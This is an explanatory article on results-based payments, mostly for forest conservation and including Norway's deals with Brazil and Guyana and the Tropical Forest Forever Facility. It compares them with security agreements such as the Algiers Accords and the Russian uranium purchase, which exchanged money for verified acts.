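By 2018 Norway had paid Brazil 7.4 billion kroner. That year the auditors called the results of Norway's forest spending "delayed and uncertain". They concluded that Norway was paying for emission reductions that might not last, and that its ministry could do little when a partner country lost interest. They also criticised the ministry for not collecting and analysing data on results systematically, which limited what it could learn.

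The auditors also worried about displacement. Norway paid only for results in the Brazilian Amazon, while Brazil had no detailed information on clearing in the Cerrado, the savanna region next to it. The auditors cited research showing that clearing and other land-use change produced as much greenhouse gas in the Cerrado as in the Amazon in 2016, although the Cerrado is half the size. If ranchers had moved there, the Amazon figures would have improved without an equal reduction in Brazil's emissions.

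Norway's Office of the Auditor General reviewed the Norwegian International Climate and Forest Initiative to check how well the Ministry of Climate and Environment managed its money, but didn't estimate how much forest the payments had saved. The climate minister, Ola Elvestuen, accepted the auditors' recommendations but disagreed with some of their main conclusions, according to the ministry's *OAG reviews the Norwegian International Climate and Forest Initiative* (2018). *Launch of the Evaluation Programme 2026–2027*, from the Norwegian government agency Norec, lists the initiative among the subjects that Norway's aid evaluators will examine.

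### What a payment can do without changing a decision

A government that already wants to stop illegal clearing may lack inspectors, vehicles or fire crews, and payments for last year's results can pay for them next year. Brazil's record is good evidence that enforcement works: clearing fell as the government strengthened enforcement after 2004, rose after it weakened, and fell again from 2023. The evidence that Norway's money added to enforcement is much weaker. A finance ministry can cut an agency's budget when a donor adds to it, leaving total spending unchanged. Clearing also fell by about 22 percent in the forest year to July 2023, but the Amazon Fund had resumed work only seven months before that year ended, so little new money can have reached inspectors. Enforcement money the fund has approved since then may have helped later.

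Payments can also help an environment minister persuade colleagues who represent farmers and miners to restrict clearing, because the prospect of foreign money gives the minister a financial argument. SPCC's *New evaluation of Norway's International Climate and Forest Initiative* (2014) reports that an evaluation of the initiative concluded that Norway had "created the political space" to improve forest governance. Indonesia's moratorium fits that description. But the evidence is mostly the order of events and evaluators' judgement, with no comparison to show what ministers would have done without the prospect of payment. Foreign money can also become a political liability, as when Bolsonaro presented the Amazon Fund as foreign interference.

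Results-based payment works only while people believe that the money will come. A 2014 evaluation published by Norad, Norway's aid agency, described uncertainty about results-based funding as "the single greatest risk to progress", as quoted in Mongabay's *Norway puts $1.6B into rainforest conservation* (2014).

Laing thinks the agreement's main effect in Guyana may have been to give climate change, forests and Indigenous rights a lasting place in national debate. CGD notes that the government elected in 2015 kept the main elements of the low-carbon strategy, although its parties had been in opposition when the previous government launched it. But Norway was withholding 40 million dollars at the time over whether the new government would keep the strategy, which weakens this evidence.

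Guyana's clearest lasting gain is its ability to measure its own forest. Norway paid for the monitoring system, and Timothy Pearson, a carbon accounting specialist who worked on it, told Mongabay that Guyana had gone from relatively low capacity to "very impressive on a global scale". By 2022 Guyana had a record of its forest that it could show to buyers of carbon credits such as Hess.

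## What changes when the money is set aside in advance?

Norway's forest partners performed first and then had to hope that Norway would pay. Other payers have tried to remove that worry by collecting the money beforehand. Full escrow would remove it, but few funds go that far. In most of them, somebody can still refuse or reduce the payment once the result is in:

| Fund | Where the money is before the result | Who can still withhold it afterwards |
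|---|---|---|
| Forest Carbon Partnership Facility | In a World Bank trust fund, with a purchase contract for each country | The World Bank, if the country hasn't met the contract's conditions |
| Green Climate Fund pilot | In a pool that no country has a claim on | The fund's board, which decides on each payment |
| EU Recovery and Resilience Facility | Reserved by law for each member state | The European Commission, if it judges that the state missed a milestone |
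| Tropical Forest Forever Facility | In bonds, whose surplus goes to forest countries | No single government, but investors collect first and may leave nothing |

### Purchase contracts at the World Bank

The Forest Carbon Partnership Facility is a World Bank programme launched at the Bali conference in 2007. Its Carbon Fund opened in 2011 and collected about 900 million dollars, mostly from governments, with Germany and Norway contributing the most. The Bank then signed contracts with 15 countries to buy up to about 720 million dollars' worth of emission reductions at 5 dollars a tonne.

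| Seller | Contract signed | Most it could earn | First payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozambique | Early 2019 | $50 million for 10 million tonnes | $6.4 million, October 2021 |
| Ghana | Mid-2019 | $50 million for 10 million tonnes | $4.9 million, January 2023 |
| Vietnam | October 2020 | $51.5 million for 10.3 million tonnes | The full sum, by March 2024 |
| Indonesia (East Kalimantan) | December 2020 | $110 million for 22 million tonnes | $20.9 million as an advance, November 2022 |

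These sellers waited between two and three and a half years from contract to first payment, although the money was already set aside. Ghana's first payment covered only the second half of 2019. It was about a tenth of the contract, roughly what a country on schedule would have earned in those six months, but it came three years late. Before the Bank could pay, a country had to report its result, get it verified, agree on a plan for sharing the money and show that it had the right to sell the emission reductions. These conditions protect the people who live in the forest, but they also mean that the Bank can owe nothing for years after emissions have fallen.

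Once the donors had committed the money to the trust fund, they had nothing to gain by refusing to pay. This holds only up to the amount in the contract. Vietnam cut emissions by about 16 million tonnes over the period, but its contract covered only 10.3 million. A seller that falls short earns less, and the unspent money stays with the fund.

Contributors and forest countries met in Paris in June and July 2026 to discuss how to go "through and beyond" the current model. Their agenda, the Forest Carbon Partnership Facility's *Joint Green Carbon Funds Meeting* (2026), includes ways to speed up carbon credit delivery.

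### A pool with no names on it

The Green Climate Fund, which governments set up under the UN climate convention, opened a 500 million dollar pilot in October 2017 to pay countries for forest results. It paid 5 dollars a tonne, with a small bonus for benefits other than carbon, and accepted results from 2014 to 2018. Countries applied with results they already had, and the board decided on each application. By November 2020 it had approved about 497 million dollars for eight countries, which left almost nothing for a ninth country with equally good results.

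In February 2019 the board approved 96.5 million dollars for Brazil, the first payment under the pilot, for about 19 million tonnes of emissions avoided in 2014 and 2015. Those tonnes were less than 2 percent of the reductions Brazil reported for those years. Jair Bolsonaro had been president for less than two months, and forest clearing in the year to July 2018 had been 50 percent higher than in 2014.

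Environmental groups objected that the Green Climate Fund was rewarding Brazil for a success that was already being reversed. They also pointed out that the pilot didn't exist in 2014, so the prospect of its money can't have prevented any deforestation that year. The second objection is stronger. A payer that refuses to honour an old result because of new conduct makes its promises worthless, as Norway risked doing when it held back Guyana's 40 million dollars after the 2015 election. But the fund had promised Brazil nothing in 2014, so it could have declined without breaking its word and spent the 96.5 million dollars on future results.

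The board's decision can be defended as a signal to other countries that a new fund would pay for verified results whoever was in office. Six months later Norway suspended its own payment to Brazil over the abolished committees. The Green Climate Fund was less exposed to that dispute because its money went to a separate programme run by the United Nations Development Programme.

### The European Union's milestones

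The Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's largest attempt to pay governments for results, had up to 724 billion euros to offer in grants and loans. The EU created it in 2021 to help member states recover from the pandemic, and borrowed the money on financial markets. Each state negotiated a plan with milestones, such as passing a pension law, and targets, such as renovating a given number of homes. The EU reserved each state's share through a regulation and a decision for that country. States had until 31 August 2026 to reach their last milestones, and the Commission has until the end of that year to pay.

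A state can ask for money up to twice a year. The Commission has two months to assess the request, and a committee of officials from the member states gives its opinion before the Commission pays. If the state has missed a milestone, the Commission pays for the rest and suspends the amount tied to the missed one. If the state still hasn't met the milestone after six months, the Commission permanently cuts that amount.

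The Commission values each milestone or target by dividing the country's total allocation by its number of milestones and targets, then raising or lowering the result according to importance. If a country has been allocated 10 billion euros in grants and has 200 milestones and targets, an ordinary one is worth 50 million euros and a major reform several times as much. The Commission first used the method in 2023, after Lithuania had met 31 of the 33 milestones and targets in its first payment request. It paid Lithuania about 540 million euros and suspended about 25 million because two tax measures were unfinished.

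Reducing the payment for each missed step is a better response to partial failure than ending the deal, because the recipient loses some money but can still earn the rest. Norway and Guyana had agreed on a scale of reductions for forest clearing rates between 0.056 and 0.1 percent, but Norway and Brazil had not agreed how much to reduce payments if a committee was abolished.

The Commission required a few states to meet certain milestones before it would pay them for any others. Poland received nothing against its milestones until 2024 because of changes an earlier government had made to its courts. The Commission released the money after a new government took office and presented a plan to restore judicial independence, although most of the promised laws had not passed. The assessor's decision on whether a milestone is met can therefore depend on how far it trusts the government, even when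 the milestones are in a legal text. A member state that thinks the Commission has judged it unfairly can at least sue in the EU's Court of Justice, an option no forest country had against Norway.

In 2023 the European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's spending, reported that the Commission checked whether states had reached their milestones but did too little to check whether they had followed EU rules on matters such as public procurement. In 2024 it found that the scheme's payments didn't necessarily reflect how many milestones a state had reached or how important they were, and that about half of the money 15 countries had received had not yet reached the companies and households meant to use it. It also warned that the Commission had no power to recover payments for a project's early milestones if the state never finished the project.

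Milestones also differ from results, because a state can pass a law on time and earn its money whether or not the law works. Verifying a milestone is therefore much easier than verifying avoided deforestation, but much less informative about results.

### Four dollars for a standing hectare

Brazil proposed the Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF) in 2023 and launched it at the Belém climate conference in November 2025. The World Bank's *Tropical Forest Forever Facility* describes its two parts as a financial engine and a disbursement arm. Governments and philanthropies, the sponsors, lend to an investment fund. Private investors lend it about four times as much, and the fund buys bonds with the total. If the bonds earn more than the fund owes its lenders, the surplus goes to the disbursement arm, which pays forest countries.

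TFFF (2025), the facility's third concept note, sets the payment at about 4 dollars a year for each hectare of standing tropical rainforest. Up to 74 countries, with over a billion hectares between them, could take part. For every hectare a country clears, the facility subtracts 100 hectares from the area it pays for, or 200 if the country is clearing between 0.3 and 0.5 percent of its forest a year. It subtracts 35 for each hectare degraded by fire.

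For a country with 10 million hectares of forest and no fires, the rule gives these payments at the full price:

| Forest cleared in the year | Hectares taken off | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $40 million |
| 0.1% | 1 million | $36 million |
| 0.2% | 2 million | $32 million |
| 0.29% | 2.9 million | $28.4 million |
| 0.31% | 6.2 million | $15.2 million |
| 0.5% | 10 million | Nothing |

As the rule is written, crossing the 0.3 percent threshold costs this country 12 million dollars at once, because the higher deduction applies to every hectare it cleared that year, not just those above it. A country near the threshold therefore has strong reasons to stay below it and to dispute its satellite images.

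In effect, the facility's baseline is zero deforestation for every country. Three other tests partly serve as a baseline. According to Carbon Brief's *COP30*, the draft rules admit a country only if it has cleared no more than 0.5 percent of its forest a year, averaged over three years. Land counts as forest if trees cover at least 20 to 30 percent of it. The UN's *TFFF Solutions Dialogue Concept Note* adds that a country can stay in the scheme only if its deforestation rate does not rise. This last test compares a country with its own past and, read strictly, could exclude Guyana for a rise from 0.05 to 0.06 percent.

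In 2017 Guyana cleared 8,850 of its roughly 18.4 million hectares of forest. Under this scheme it would have earned about $70 million for the year, compared with the roughly $40 million Norway was willing to pay. Most of the $70 million would have been for forest that nobody was about to cut. If Guyana had cleared nothing, it would have earned only $3.5 million more.

The country has a modest incentive to keep one more hectare of forest standing. Clearing it costs the country 400 dollars, or about 1.10 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide if a hectare holds 367 tonnes. Under Norway's formula for Guyana, the same hectare was worth 1,835 dollars. Regnskogfondet (2025), a report from Norway's Rainforest Foundation, cites an estimate of 450 to 850 dollars by the consultancy Vista Analyse, which probably also counts the 4 dollars lost in every later year. That is more than some of the least profitable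 land uses earn, such as small-scale cattle farming, but less than soy or gold.

The TFFF would pay for every hectare, which Norway never did in Brazil. Clearing in the Brazilian Amazon fell by 2,396 km² between the last two forest years. At the TFFF's full price, that would have raised Brazil's annual payment by about 96 million dollars without any negotiation. Norway's whole donation for 2026 is worth 64 million. But if fire degraded a million hectares in a drought year, Brazil would lose 140 million dollars, more than the 96 million gained, partly because of weather it doesn't control.

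Countries may use their own satellite monitoring if it meets the facility's standards. At the 2026 climate conference in Antalya, Indonesia asked for the fund to recognise national systems. But Carbon Brief's *Forest funding pledges fall short* (2026) cites an earlier report that Indonesia has threatened people who download its forest data with prison. A payer can hardly check a national figure if outsiders aren't allowed to see the data behind it.

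### Who could still say no?

Sponsors could not withhold a forest country's payment over a decision they disliked by the Brazilian or Indonesian government, because they would already have lent their money. Norway's loan would not fall due until 2075. The World Bank, as trustee, would pay as the board directs, according to COP30's *The World Bank Confirmed as Trustee and Interim Host*. TFFF (2026) reports that the facility's charter, adopted on 22 July 2026, gives sponsors and forest countries equal numbers of seats on the board, with Norway and Brazil as its first co-chairs. In Guyana's trustee fund, by contrast, Norway could block a project on its own.

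The rules on spending are lighter too. Each country must direct at least 20 percent of the money to Indigenous peoples and local communities and publish a list of the policies it pays for. Otherwise it decides how to spend the money, so there would be fewer grounds for the kind of dispute that held up Indonesia's first payment.

The uncertainty moves to the bond market. The investment fund pays its private lenders first, then its sponsors, and forest countries last. If there isn't enough, it can cut the payment per hectare and make up the difference in a better year, but it doesn't have to. Harstad uses round numbers in Eco-Business' *How (not) to conserve tropical forests*. Investors might accept 5 percent, and the portfolio might earn 8. If sponsors also get 5 percent, and the surplus is spread over a billion hectares before any deductions, the results are:

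| Portfolio return | Surplus per hectare with $125 billion invested | Surplus per hectare with $50 billion invested |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | $3.75 | $1.50 |
| 7% | $2.50 | $1.00 |
| 6% | $1.25 | $0.50 |
| 5% | Nothing | Nothing |

Each percentage point off the return removes a third of the surplus that an 8 percent return would give. Deductions, and countries that don't join, would leave more for each remaining hectare. The table still gives cause for concern, because the original plan was for 125 billion dollars and the facility's backers now describe a first stage of 50 billion. The penalty for clearing shrinks along with the payment. Mongabay's *Brazil launches fund tying forest cash to steep deforestation penalties* (2025) reports that if the price falls below 4 dollars a hectare, the 400 dollar deduction for each cleared hectare is replaced by the payment for 100 hectares. At 1.50 dollars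 a hectare, clearing one hectare would cost 150 dollars.

Bond investors earn more than the safe rate because they accept the risk of losses. *Norway pledges $3B for forest fund, with conditions*, by Carvalho and Sousa, quotes BloombergNEF analysts who called this spread "not a money faucet, but a risk premium". If bonds from emerging economies did badly, the forest payments would stop and the sponsors' money would absorb the private investors' losses. That could happen in a global downturn, when forest countries are already short of money.

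### What Norway would owe under its own conditions

Norway's pledge is the largest, a loan of up to 3 billion dollars paid out by 2035, but its conditions let Norway withhold the whole loan before the fund exists. The Norwegian Government (2025) required that the facility mobilise at least 10 billion dollars by the end of 2026, that Norway provide no more than 20 percent of the total, and that the financial model be sustainable with an acceptable level of risk. Parliament must also approve the loan.

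The first condition has changed since the launch. Carvalho and Sousa reported it as at least 9.8 billion dollars from other donors. The Norwegian government edited its announcement four days later, and it now requires 10 billion in all. According to the government's *Q&A Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF)* (2026), this must come from sponsor countries, so money from philanthropies may not count. The same page gives the threshold as 100 billion kroner, which is about 10.6 billion dollars, rather than 10 billion, at the November 2026 exchange rate.

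Brazil counted 7.8 billion dollars in November 2026. Meia Hora, a Rio de Janeiro newspaper, lists the pledges, and other reports supply some of the terms:

| Sponsor | Pledge | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Up to $3 billion | The conditions above |
| Brazil | $1 billion | |
| Indonesia | $1 billion | Once Brazil moves forward with its own contribution |
| Germany | €1 billion | |
| United Kingdom | About $540 million | A loan |
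| Netherlands | $500 million | Over ten years |
| France | €500 million | Under conditions, by 2030 |
| Luxembourg | €50 million | Plus a yearly contribution |
| Portugal and two private donors | $16 million | |

The total includes Norway's 3 billion in full, which is 38 percent of it and nearly twice the permitted share. The others have pledged about 4.8 billion. If N is Norway's loan, the cap requires

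N ≤ 0.2 × (4.8 + N), which simplifies to N ≤ 4.8/4 = 1.2 billion dollars.

A 20 percent share for Norway comes to 1.2 billion dollars, which gives the facility a total of 6 billion. Taking 20 percent of 7.8 billion would give 1.56 billion, which is too high because reducing Norway's share also reduces the total. Since 6 billion is below the 10 billion minimum, Norway currently owes nothing.

The gap is therefore wider than the 2.2 billion that Brazil announced. For the total to reach 10 billion with Norway at 20 percent, the others must bring 8 billion, which is 3.2 billion more than they have promised:

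| Pledged by others | Most that Norway could lend | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $4.8 billion (November 2026) | $1.2 billion | $6 billion |
| $7 billion | $1.75 billion | $8.75 billion |
| $8 billion | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| $12 billion | $3 billion | $15 billion |

Norway would lend the full 3 billion only if the others raised their pledges to two and a half times the present level. Its prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, seemed to accept this in Antalya, where Carbon Brief quoted him as ready to contribute "up to 20%" of the initial 10 billion, or 2 billion. In *Statement by the Prime Minister on the launch of the Tropical Forest* (Støre, 2025), he had already described the 20 percent limit as following from the 10 billion minimum. So Norway was never going to lend the full 3 billion at the threshold it had set.

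The cap works like a matching offer, because Norway can add 1 dollar for every 4 that other countries add. This gives them a reason to contribute, whereas Harstad's model of many buyers predicts that each will wait for somebody else. Near the deadline, the minimum can discourage contributions, because a government that expects the total to fall short has little reason to put money into a fund that Norway may be about to leave. Indonesia is waiting for Brazil, and Norway's contribution depends on what all the others add. Without Indonesia's billion, Norway's ceiling would drop to 0.95 billion.

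New money has come slowly. The Netherlands announced its 500 million on the day after Lula's re-election, and the only addition at the forest summit in Antalya on 11 November was 88 million dollars from philanthropies. Canada and China have held back, according to unnamed sources in Exame's *Na COP31, sobram aplausos a Lula, mas ainda faltam US$ 2,1 bi* (2026), though Brazilian diplomats still hoped for a large Canadian pledge by December. TNOnline's *COP31* reported that Støre expected to reach the target by early 2027, though it doesn't quote him saying so. That would miss Norway's own deadline, and Norway has not announced an extension.

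Norway's parliament is a further obstacle. In June 2026 all four opposition parties to the right of the government opposed the loan (Amland (2026), in *Norwegian government heads for a risky parliamentary showdown on TFFF*). An adviser to one of them, the Christian Democrats, saw a significant risk of losing the entire sum. The finance ministry then promised not to commit the state before parliament had approved the money. The climate ministry hired Knut Kjær, often described as the father of Norway's oil fund, to review the financial model (Amland (2026), in *Veterans of Norwegian oil fund to review Brazil's Tropical Forest Forever fund*). According to Development Today, half of the loan, up to 1.5 billion kroner a year, would come out of the 4 billion a year that Norway spends on its existing rainforest programme. Unless parliament enlarged that programme, the new fund would compete for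 money with the payments to Brazil and Indonesia.

Human Rights Watch writes that the facility plans to make its first payments to forest countries in 2027. Brazil's government had earlier said that payments would start in 2028 and might be smaller than planned, according to Mongabay's *Brazil's forest fund faces a slow takeoff at COP30 despite initial support* (2025). The later date looks more realistic because, in mid-November 2026, the investment fund had not yet been set up in Luxembourg and had no bank account, and the facility still had to write its operations manual.

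Some campaigners oppose the Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF). The Global Forest Coalition's *The Clock is Ticking for TFFF* (2026) calls it a "false solution" that relies on private investors and the debt of poorer countries, and mentions a statement by 205 organisations rejecting it.

### Bonds that cost less when the forest survives

Harstad doubts that the facility would change much even if it raised the money. A government deciding whether to restrain farmers this year doesn't know how much it will earn, or whether the payment will arrive while it is still in office. A later government could start clearing again and lose only future payments. Norway's payments in arrears had the same problems, and setting the capital aside doesn't solve them. Norway's partners at least knew the price per tonne, whereas a forest country in the TFFF would have to guess how the bond market will perform.

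His alternative is sustainability-linked debt, where the interest rate a country pays depends on whether it meets agreed targets. Chile and Uruguay issued such bonds in 2022, Thailand in 2024 and Slovenia in 2025. One of Uruguay's targets concerns its native forest. The interest rate rises if Uruguay conserves too little and falls if it exceeds the target.

Suppose a country borrows 1 billion dollars for 20 years at 6 percent, and the rate falls to 4 percent in any year when clearing stays below an agreed level. The country saves 20 million dollars each year it meets the target. It has the billion from the start, so it doesn't have to discount a distant reward. More important, the reward is interest the country doesn't pay, so the lender can't withhold it. A lender that disputed the result would have to try to collect the unpaid interest.

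The borrower is now the one tempted to cheat, because it could stop paying altogether. But governments that borrow abroad usually waive their immunity and accept the jurisdiction of courts in New York or London, and a government that defaults may find it hard to borrow for anything. The forest target therefore gains some of the enforcement that protects ordinary debt, which Norway's memorandum with Guyana lacked. A government might still pay its ordinary bonds and default on the forest ones, so Harstad wants the contracts to include standard protections against that. The debt also outlasts elections, so a new president who wanted to clear more forest would pay higher interest from the first missed target, on money that a predecessor had already spent.

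Existing bonds offer weak incentives. Uruguay borrowed about 1.5 billion dollars, and missing or beating one target changes the interest rate by 0.15 percentage points, or about 2.25 million dollars a year. Harstad proposes longer maturities and larger adjustments in proportion to the result, with donor countries and institutional investors as the main buyers. Ordinary bondholders would ask for a higher rate at the outset to make up for a possible reduction, but a donor would accept the loss as its payment for the forest.

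The method suits countries that can already borrow at reasonable rates. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which has more rainforest than any country except Brazil, would find it much harder than Uruguay to sell a large bond, and a higher interest rate after a bad fire season would strain a budget that is already short. Bonds also have the baseline problem. Uruguay has to keep its native forest at least as large as it was in 2012, and if the forest would have survived anyway, the lender's payment achieves nothing.

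## How have states paid for verified acts in security agreements?

Governments that distrusted each other have exchanged money for a verified act within months, and once within hours, whereas Norway paid some of its forest partners years late despite being on good terms with them. The four agreements below concern hostages and nuclear material.

| Agreement | Act | Verifier | Payment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
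| Algiers Accords, 1981 | Iran lets 52 American hostages leave | Algeria | $7.955 billion of Iran's own assets, from escrow | Both sides performed on the same day |
| Uranium purchase, 1993 | Russia dilutes 500 tonnes of weapons uranium | American monitors | About $17 billion over 20 years | Completed in 2013 |
| Agreed Framework, 1994 | North Korea freezes its plutonium programme | UN nuclear inspectors | Fuel oil every year, and two reactors later | Collapsed in 2002 |
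| Joint Plan of Action, 2013 | Iran limits enrichment and gives up its most enriched uranium gas | UN nuclear inspectors | $4.2 billion of Iran's own funds, in eight instalments | Completed, then extended |

### An escrow account in London

Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979, and ten days later President Jimmy Carter froze Iran's assets. In January 1981 Iran still held 52 hostages. Carter was due to leave office at noon on 20 January, and the two countries had no diplomatic relations that a broken promise might damage. Their discount factor was therefore close to zero, meaning that future dealings counted for almost nothing, and in that case only escrow can make a deal work.

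The Congressional Research Service, which works for the United States Congress, compiled a daily chronology from press reports that it did not verify. According to this chronology, Congressional Research Service's *The Iran Hostage Crisis* (1981), a commentary on Tehran radio ruled out the signature of either Carter or his successor, Ronald Reagan, as a guarantee. Iran wanted to see the money first. The Government of Algeria's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981) sets out the solution:

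1. The United States moved Iranian gold, securities and deposits to the Bank of England, into an account in the name of Algeria's central bank.
2. Iran let the hostages leave.
3. Algeria's government certified that all 52 had safely departed.
4. Algeria's central bank then instructed the Bank of England to pay out the money.

On 19 January Carter said the United States would release the money after Iran released the hostages, while Iran's chief negotiator, Behzad Nabavi, said the money had to come first. Both were accurate, because the money was deposited before the hostages left and paid out afterward.

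Until Algeria issued its certificate, either state could withdraw on 72 hours' notice. If Iran withdrew, the money would go straight back to the United States. If the United States withdrew, Iran would still have three days to release the hostages and collect the money, so the United States couldn't cancel the deal while the hostages were on their way to the airport.

The payment was Iran's own property, but Iran could spend only part of it. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which the accords created in The Hague, describes the division in its *Interlocutory Award* (1986). Of the $7.955 billion, $3.667 billion repaid loans from groups of banks with at least one American member. Another $1.418 billion stayed in London to cover other bank debts and disputed interest. Iran's central bank received the remaining $2.87 billion, or 36 percent.

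### Why both sides trusted Algeria

Algeria had political standing with Iran as a fellow revolutionary state. It had looked after Iranian interests in Washington since the break in relations, and in 1975 it had brokered a border agreement between Iran and Iraq. According to *The Day Algiers Secured the Release of American Hostages Held in Iran*, by the Embassy of Algeria in Washington, the American negotiator, Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher, worked in Algiers for the last two weeks of the talks, with Algeria's foreign minister as his counterpart.

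The accords also required very little trust. Algeria had to verify only whether 52 people had left Iran, and the whole world would soon know if it was wrong. It sent its own doctors to examine the hostages and its own aircraft to fetch them, so it didn't depend on either side's word. Algeria never held the money, and the Bank of England would pay only as the agreed documents specified, so an Algerian official could not have cheated without the bank's help.

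Algeria's diplomats had to mediate as well as certify. On the last day, Nabavi objected to an 11-page appendix, which he said American banks had inserted to make Iran give up its claims to anything beyond the roughly $8 billion in escrow. Bankers replied that it had been part of the package all along. According to the chronology, the Algerians persuaded Iran that the appendix did it no harm. Algeria announced at 7 a.m. Washington time on 20 January that the money was in place, and the hostages took off at about 12:25 p.m., just after Reagan's inauguration.

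Disputes arose later over matters that the escrow didn't cover. The 3.667 billion dollars for bank loans was too much, because some banks had already been paid. With refunds and interest, the surplus had grown to 485 million dollars by March 1986, and no document had a provision for who should get it. The United States wanted to negotiate, but the tribunal held that it would not meet its obligations until it returned the money, and Iran received about 450 million in 1987. A dissent at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1986) called the accords a "two-stage deal" and argued that the United States had done its part by unfreezing the assets in 1981.

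The account for other bank debts stayed open until a settlement recorded by the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1996) moved its balance into a third account, for American claims against Iran. Iran had promised to top up that third account whenever it fell below 500 million dollars. In the 1990s it stopped doing so, and in 2000 the tribunal found it in breach. The escrow had enforced the swap of hostages for money, but each side's later promises depended on its goodwill and on the tribunal.

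### Iran's eight instalments

In November 2013 Iran agreed an interim nuclear deal, the Joint Plan of Action, with the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Russia and China. At the time, Iran had about 200 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to nearly 20 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent, power stations use 3 to 5 percent, and weapons need about 90 percent. Enriching uranium to nearly 20 percent takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

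Iran promised to stop enriching uranium above 5 percent, dilute half of its stock enriched above that level and turn the other half into an oxide for reactor fuel. It also agreed not to expand its main nuclear plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, checked compliance and had daily access to the enrichment sites.

In return Iran could draw on its own oil revenue, of which sanctions had trapped around 100 billion dollars in foreign banks. It received 4.2 billion over six months:

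| Date in 2014 | Sum (million dollars) | Condition, besides general compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 550 | None |
| 1 March | 450 | IAEA confirms that Iran has diluted half of the amount due for dilution |
| 7 March | 550 | None |
| 10 April | 550 | None |
| 15 April | 450 | IAEA confirms that Iran has finished diluting |
| 14 May | 550 | None |
| 17 June | 550 | None |
| 20 July | 550 | IAEA confirms that Iran has kept all its commitments |

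The Jerusalem Post's *White House* reported that Iran would get eight instalments and then a further 4.2 billion on the last day. That is almost certainly a misreading, because the eight instalments add up to 4.2 billion.

Only 1.45 billion of the 4.2 billion dollars depended on a specific finding by the inspectors. The rest arrived on fixed dates unless Iran broke the agreement. But neither side ever had much to gain by cheating. A payer that defaulted would have saved at most 550 million dollars and lost Iran's cooperation on everything else. If Iran had stopped diluting its enriched uranium in March, it would have kept about a billion dollars and lost the other 3.2 billion.

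The half that Iran turned into oxide was easier to recover than the half it diluted, because a chemical plant could turn the oxide back into gas for further enrichment. The deal therefore banned such plants. The Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, cited a January 2014 IAEA report that Iran had none, and a report from that November that Iran's stock of gas enriched to 5 percent had fallen from 7,560 to 7,400 kilograms, within the agreed cap.

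The parties extended the arrangement twice, at roughly 700 million dollars a month, so by the end of June 2015 Iran had gained access to 11.9 billion. In July they concluded a full agreement that offered Iran much wider sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018 and restored the sanctions, and a year later Iran began to exceed the limits it had accepted. The restored sanctions cut Iran's later oil sales, but the United States couldn't recover the money Iran had received in 2014 and 2015.

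When the money is held in a third country, the payer may still be able to block it after the other side has performed. In September 2023, as part of a prisoner exchange, the United States let 6 billion dollars of Iranian oil money move from South Korea to accounts in Qatar, from which Iran could buy food and medicine. Iran freed five Americans. Within weeks Hamas attacked Israel, and American officials said they had agreed with Qatar to stop Iran from using the money.

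Diluting enriched uranium has come up again in newer talks. A US-Iran memorandum of June 2026, whose text appears in Semafor's *Read the US Iran deal*, commits the United States to end its sanctions but leaves the schedule to a final deal. Iran must at least dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision, according to Aaj News' *US says Iran agrees to dilute uranium under peace deal*. The 2013 deal worked partly because it set dates and sums, which this memorandum postponed.

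### Warheads into reactor fuel

The United States bought fuel that Russia had made by diluting uranium from nuclear weapons. The two governments' *Agreement Concerning the Disposition of Highly Enriched Uranium Extracted from Nuclear Weapons*, signed in February 1993, covered 500 tonnes, enough for about 20,000 warheads. Russia was to process at least 10 tonnes in each of the first five years and at least 30 tonnes in each later year. The work took 20 years, the time required at that minimum pace.

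Plants can dilute weapons uranium, enriched to 90 percent, by mixing it with uranium enriched to 1.5 percent until the mixture reaches 4.4 percent. Each tonne of weapons uranium then needs x tonnes of the less enriched uranium, where 90 + 1.5x = 4.4(1 + x). This gives x = 29.5, so one tonne of weapons uranium becomes about 30 tonnes of fuel. Russia would have had to enrich the fuel again to reverse the process, and by then the fuel was in the United States.

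Russia performed before it was paid, but only one shipment at a time. It dismantled warheads, diluted their uranium and shipped the fuel from St Petersburg. The buyer, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), paid for the enrichment work in each delivery and sold the fuel to power companies. USEC and its Russian counterpart signed their contract on 14 January 1994, according to *HEU Agreement*, from the US Department of Energy's Office of Nuclear Fuel Supply Security. The first fuel arrived in 1995.

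### Checks in both directions

*Status of highly enriched uranium (HEU) purchase agreements and HEU transparency implementation* explains that the United States wanted to know that the fuel came from weapons, and Russia wanted to know that the Americans were not using it for weapons of their own. American monitors visited the Russian plants, measured the uranium in its containers and applied seals. They later installed instruments on the pipes where the two streams of uranium met, though the first set began working only in 1999. Russian monitors could visit the American plants that received the fuel.

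The monitors saw the weapons metal only after Russian workers had cut it into shavings, so they couldn't prove that it came from any particular warhead. But Russia had little reason to cheat by enriching natural uranium and passing it off as diluted weapons material. It would have had to pay for the uranium and the enrichment, when it already owned hundreds of tonnes of surplus weapons uranium that it had paid for long before. The buyer could also test the fuel on arrival, whereas a payer for avoided deforestation receives nothing it can test.

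### The quarrel over natural uranium

The price of reactor fuel has two main parts, the natural uranium and the work of enriching it. Power companies usually supply the uranium themselves and pay an enrichment company only for the work. USEC therefore paid Russia for the work, but received natural uranium from its customers to match the fuel Russia supplied. That uranium was worth roughly a third of the fuel's total value.

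A 1996 law that prepared USEC for privatisation gave Russia ownership of this natural uranium in the United States instead of cash. American trade rules limited how much Russia could sell there, and the market price was falling, partly because USEC was about to sell large stocks of its own. Russia was delivering fuel and accumulating uranium it couldn't sell, and in 1998 it suspended deliveries.

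Congress then provided 325 million dollars for the energy department to buy the uranium, as the *Implementing Agreement* that followed records. The money covered uranium from the 1997 and 1998 deliveries. A group of Western companies took options to buy most of the uranium from later years, and Russia could take the rest home. The United States also agreed to keep its own surplus uranium off the market for ten years. Both countries valued the trade enough that their officials signed the settlement on 24 March 1999, the day NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over fierce Russian objections.

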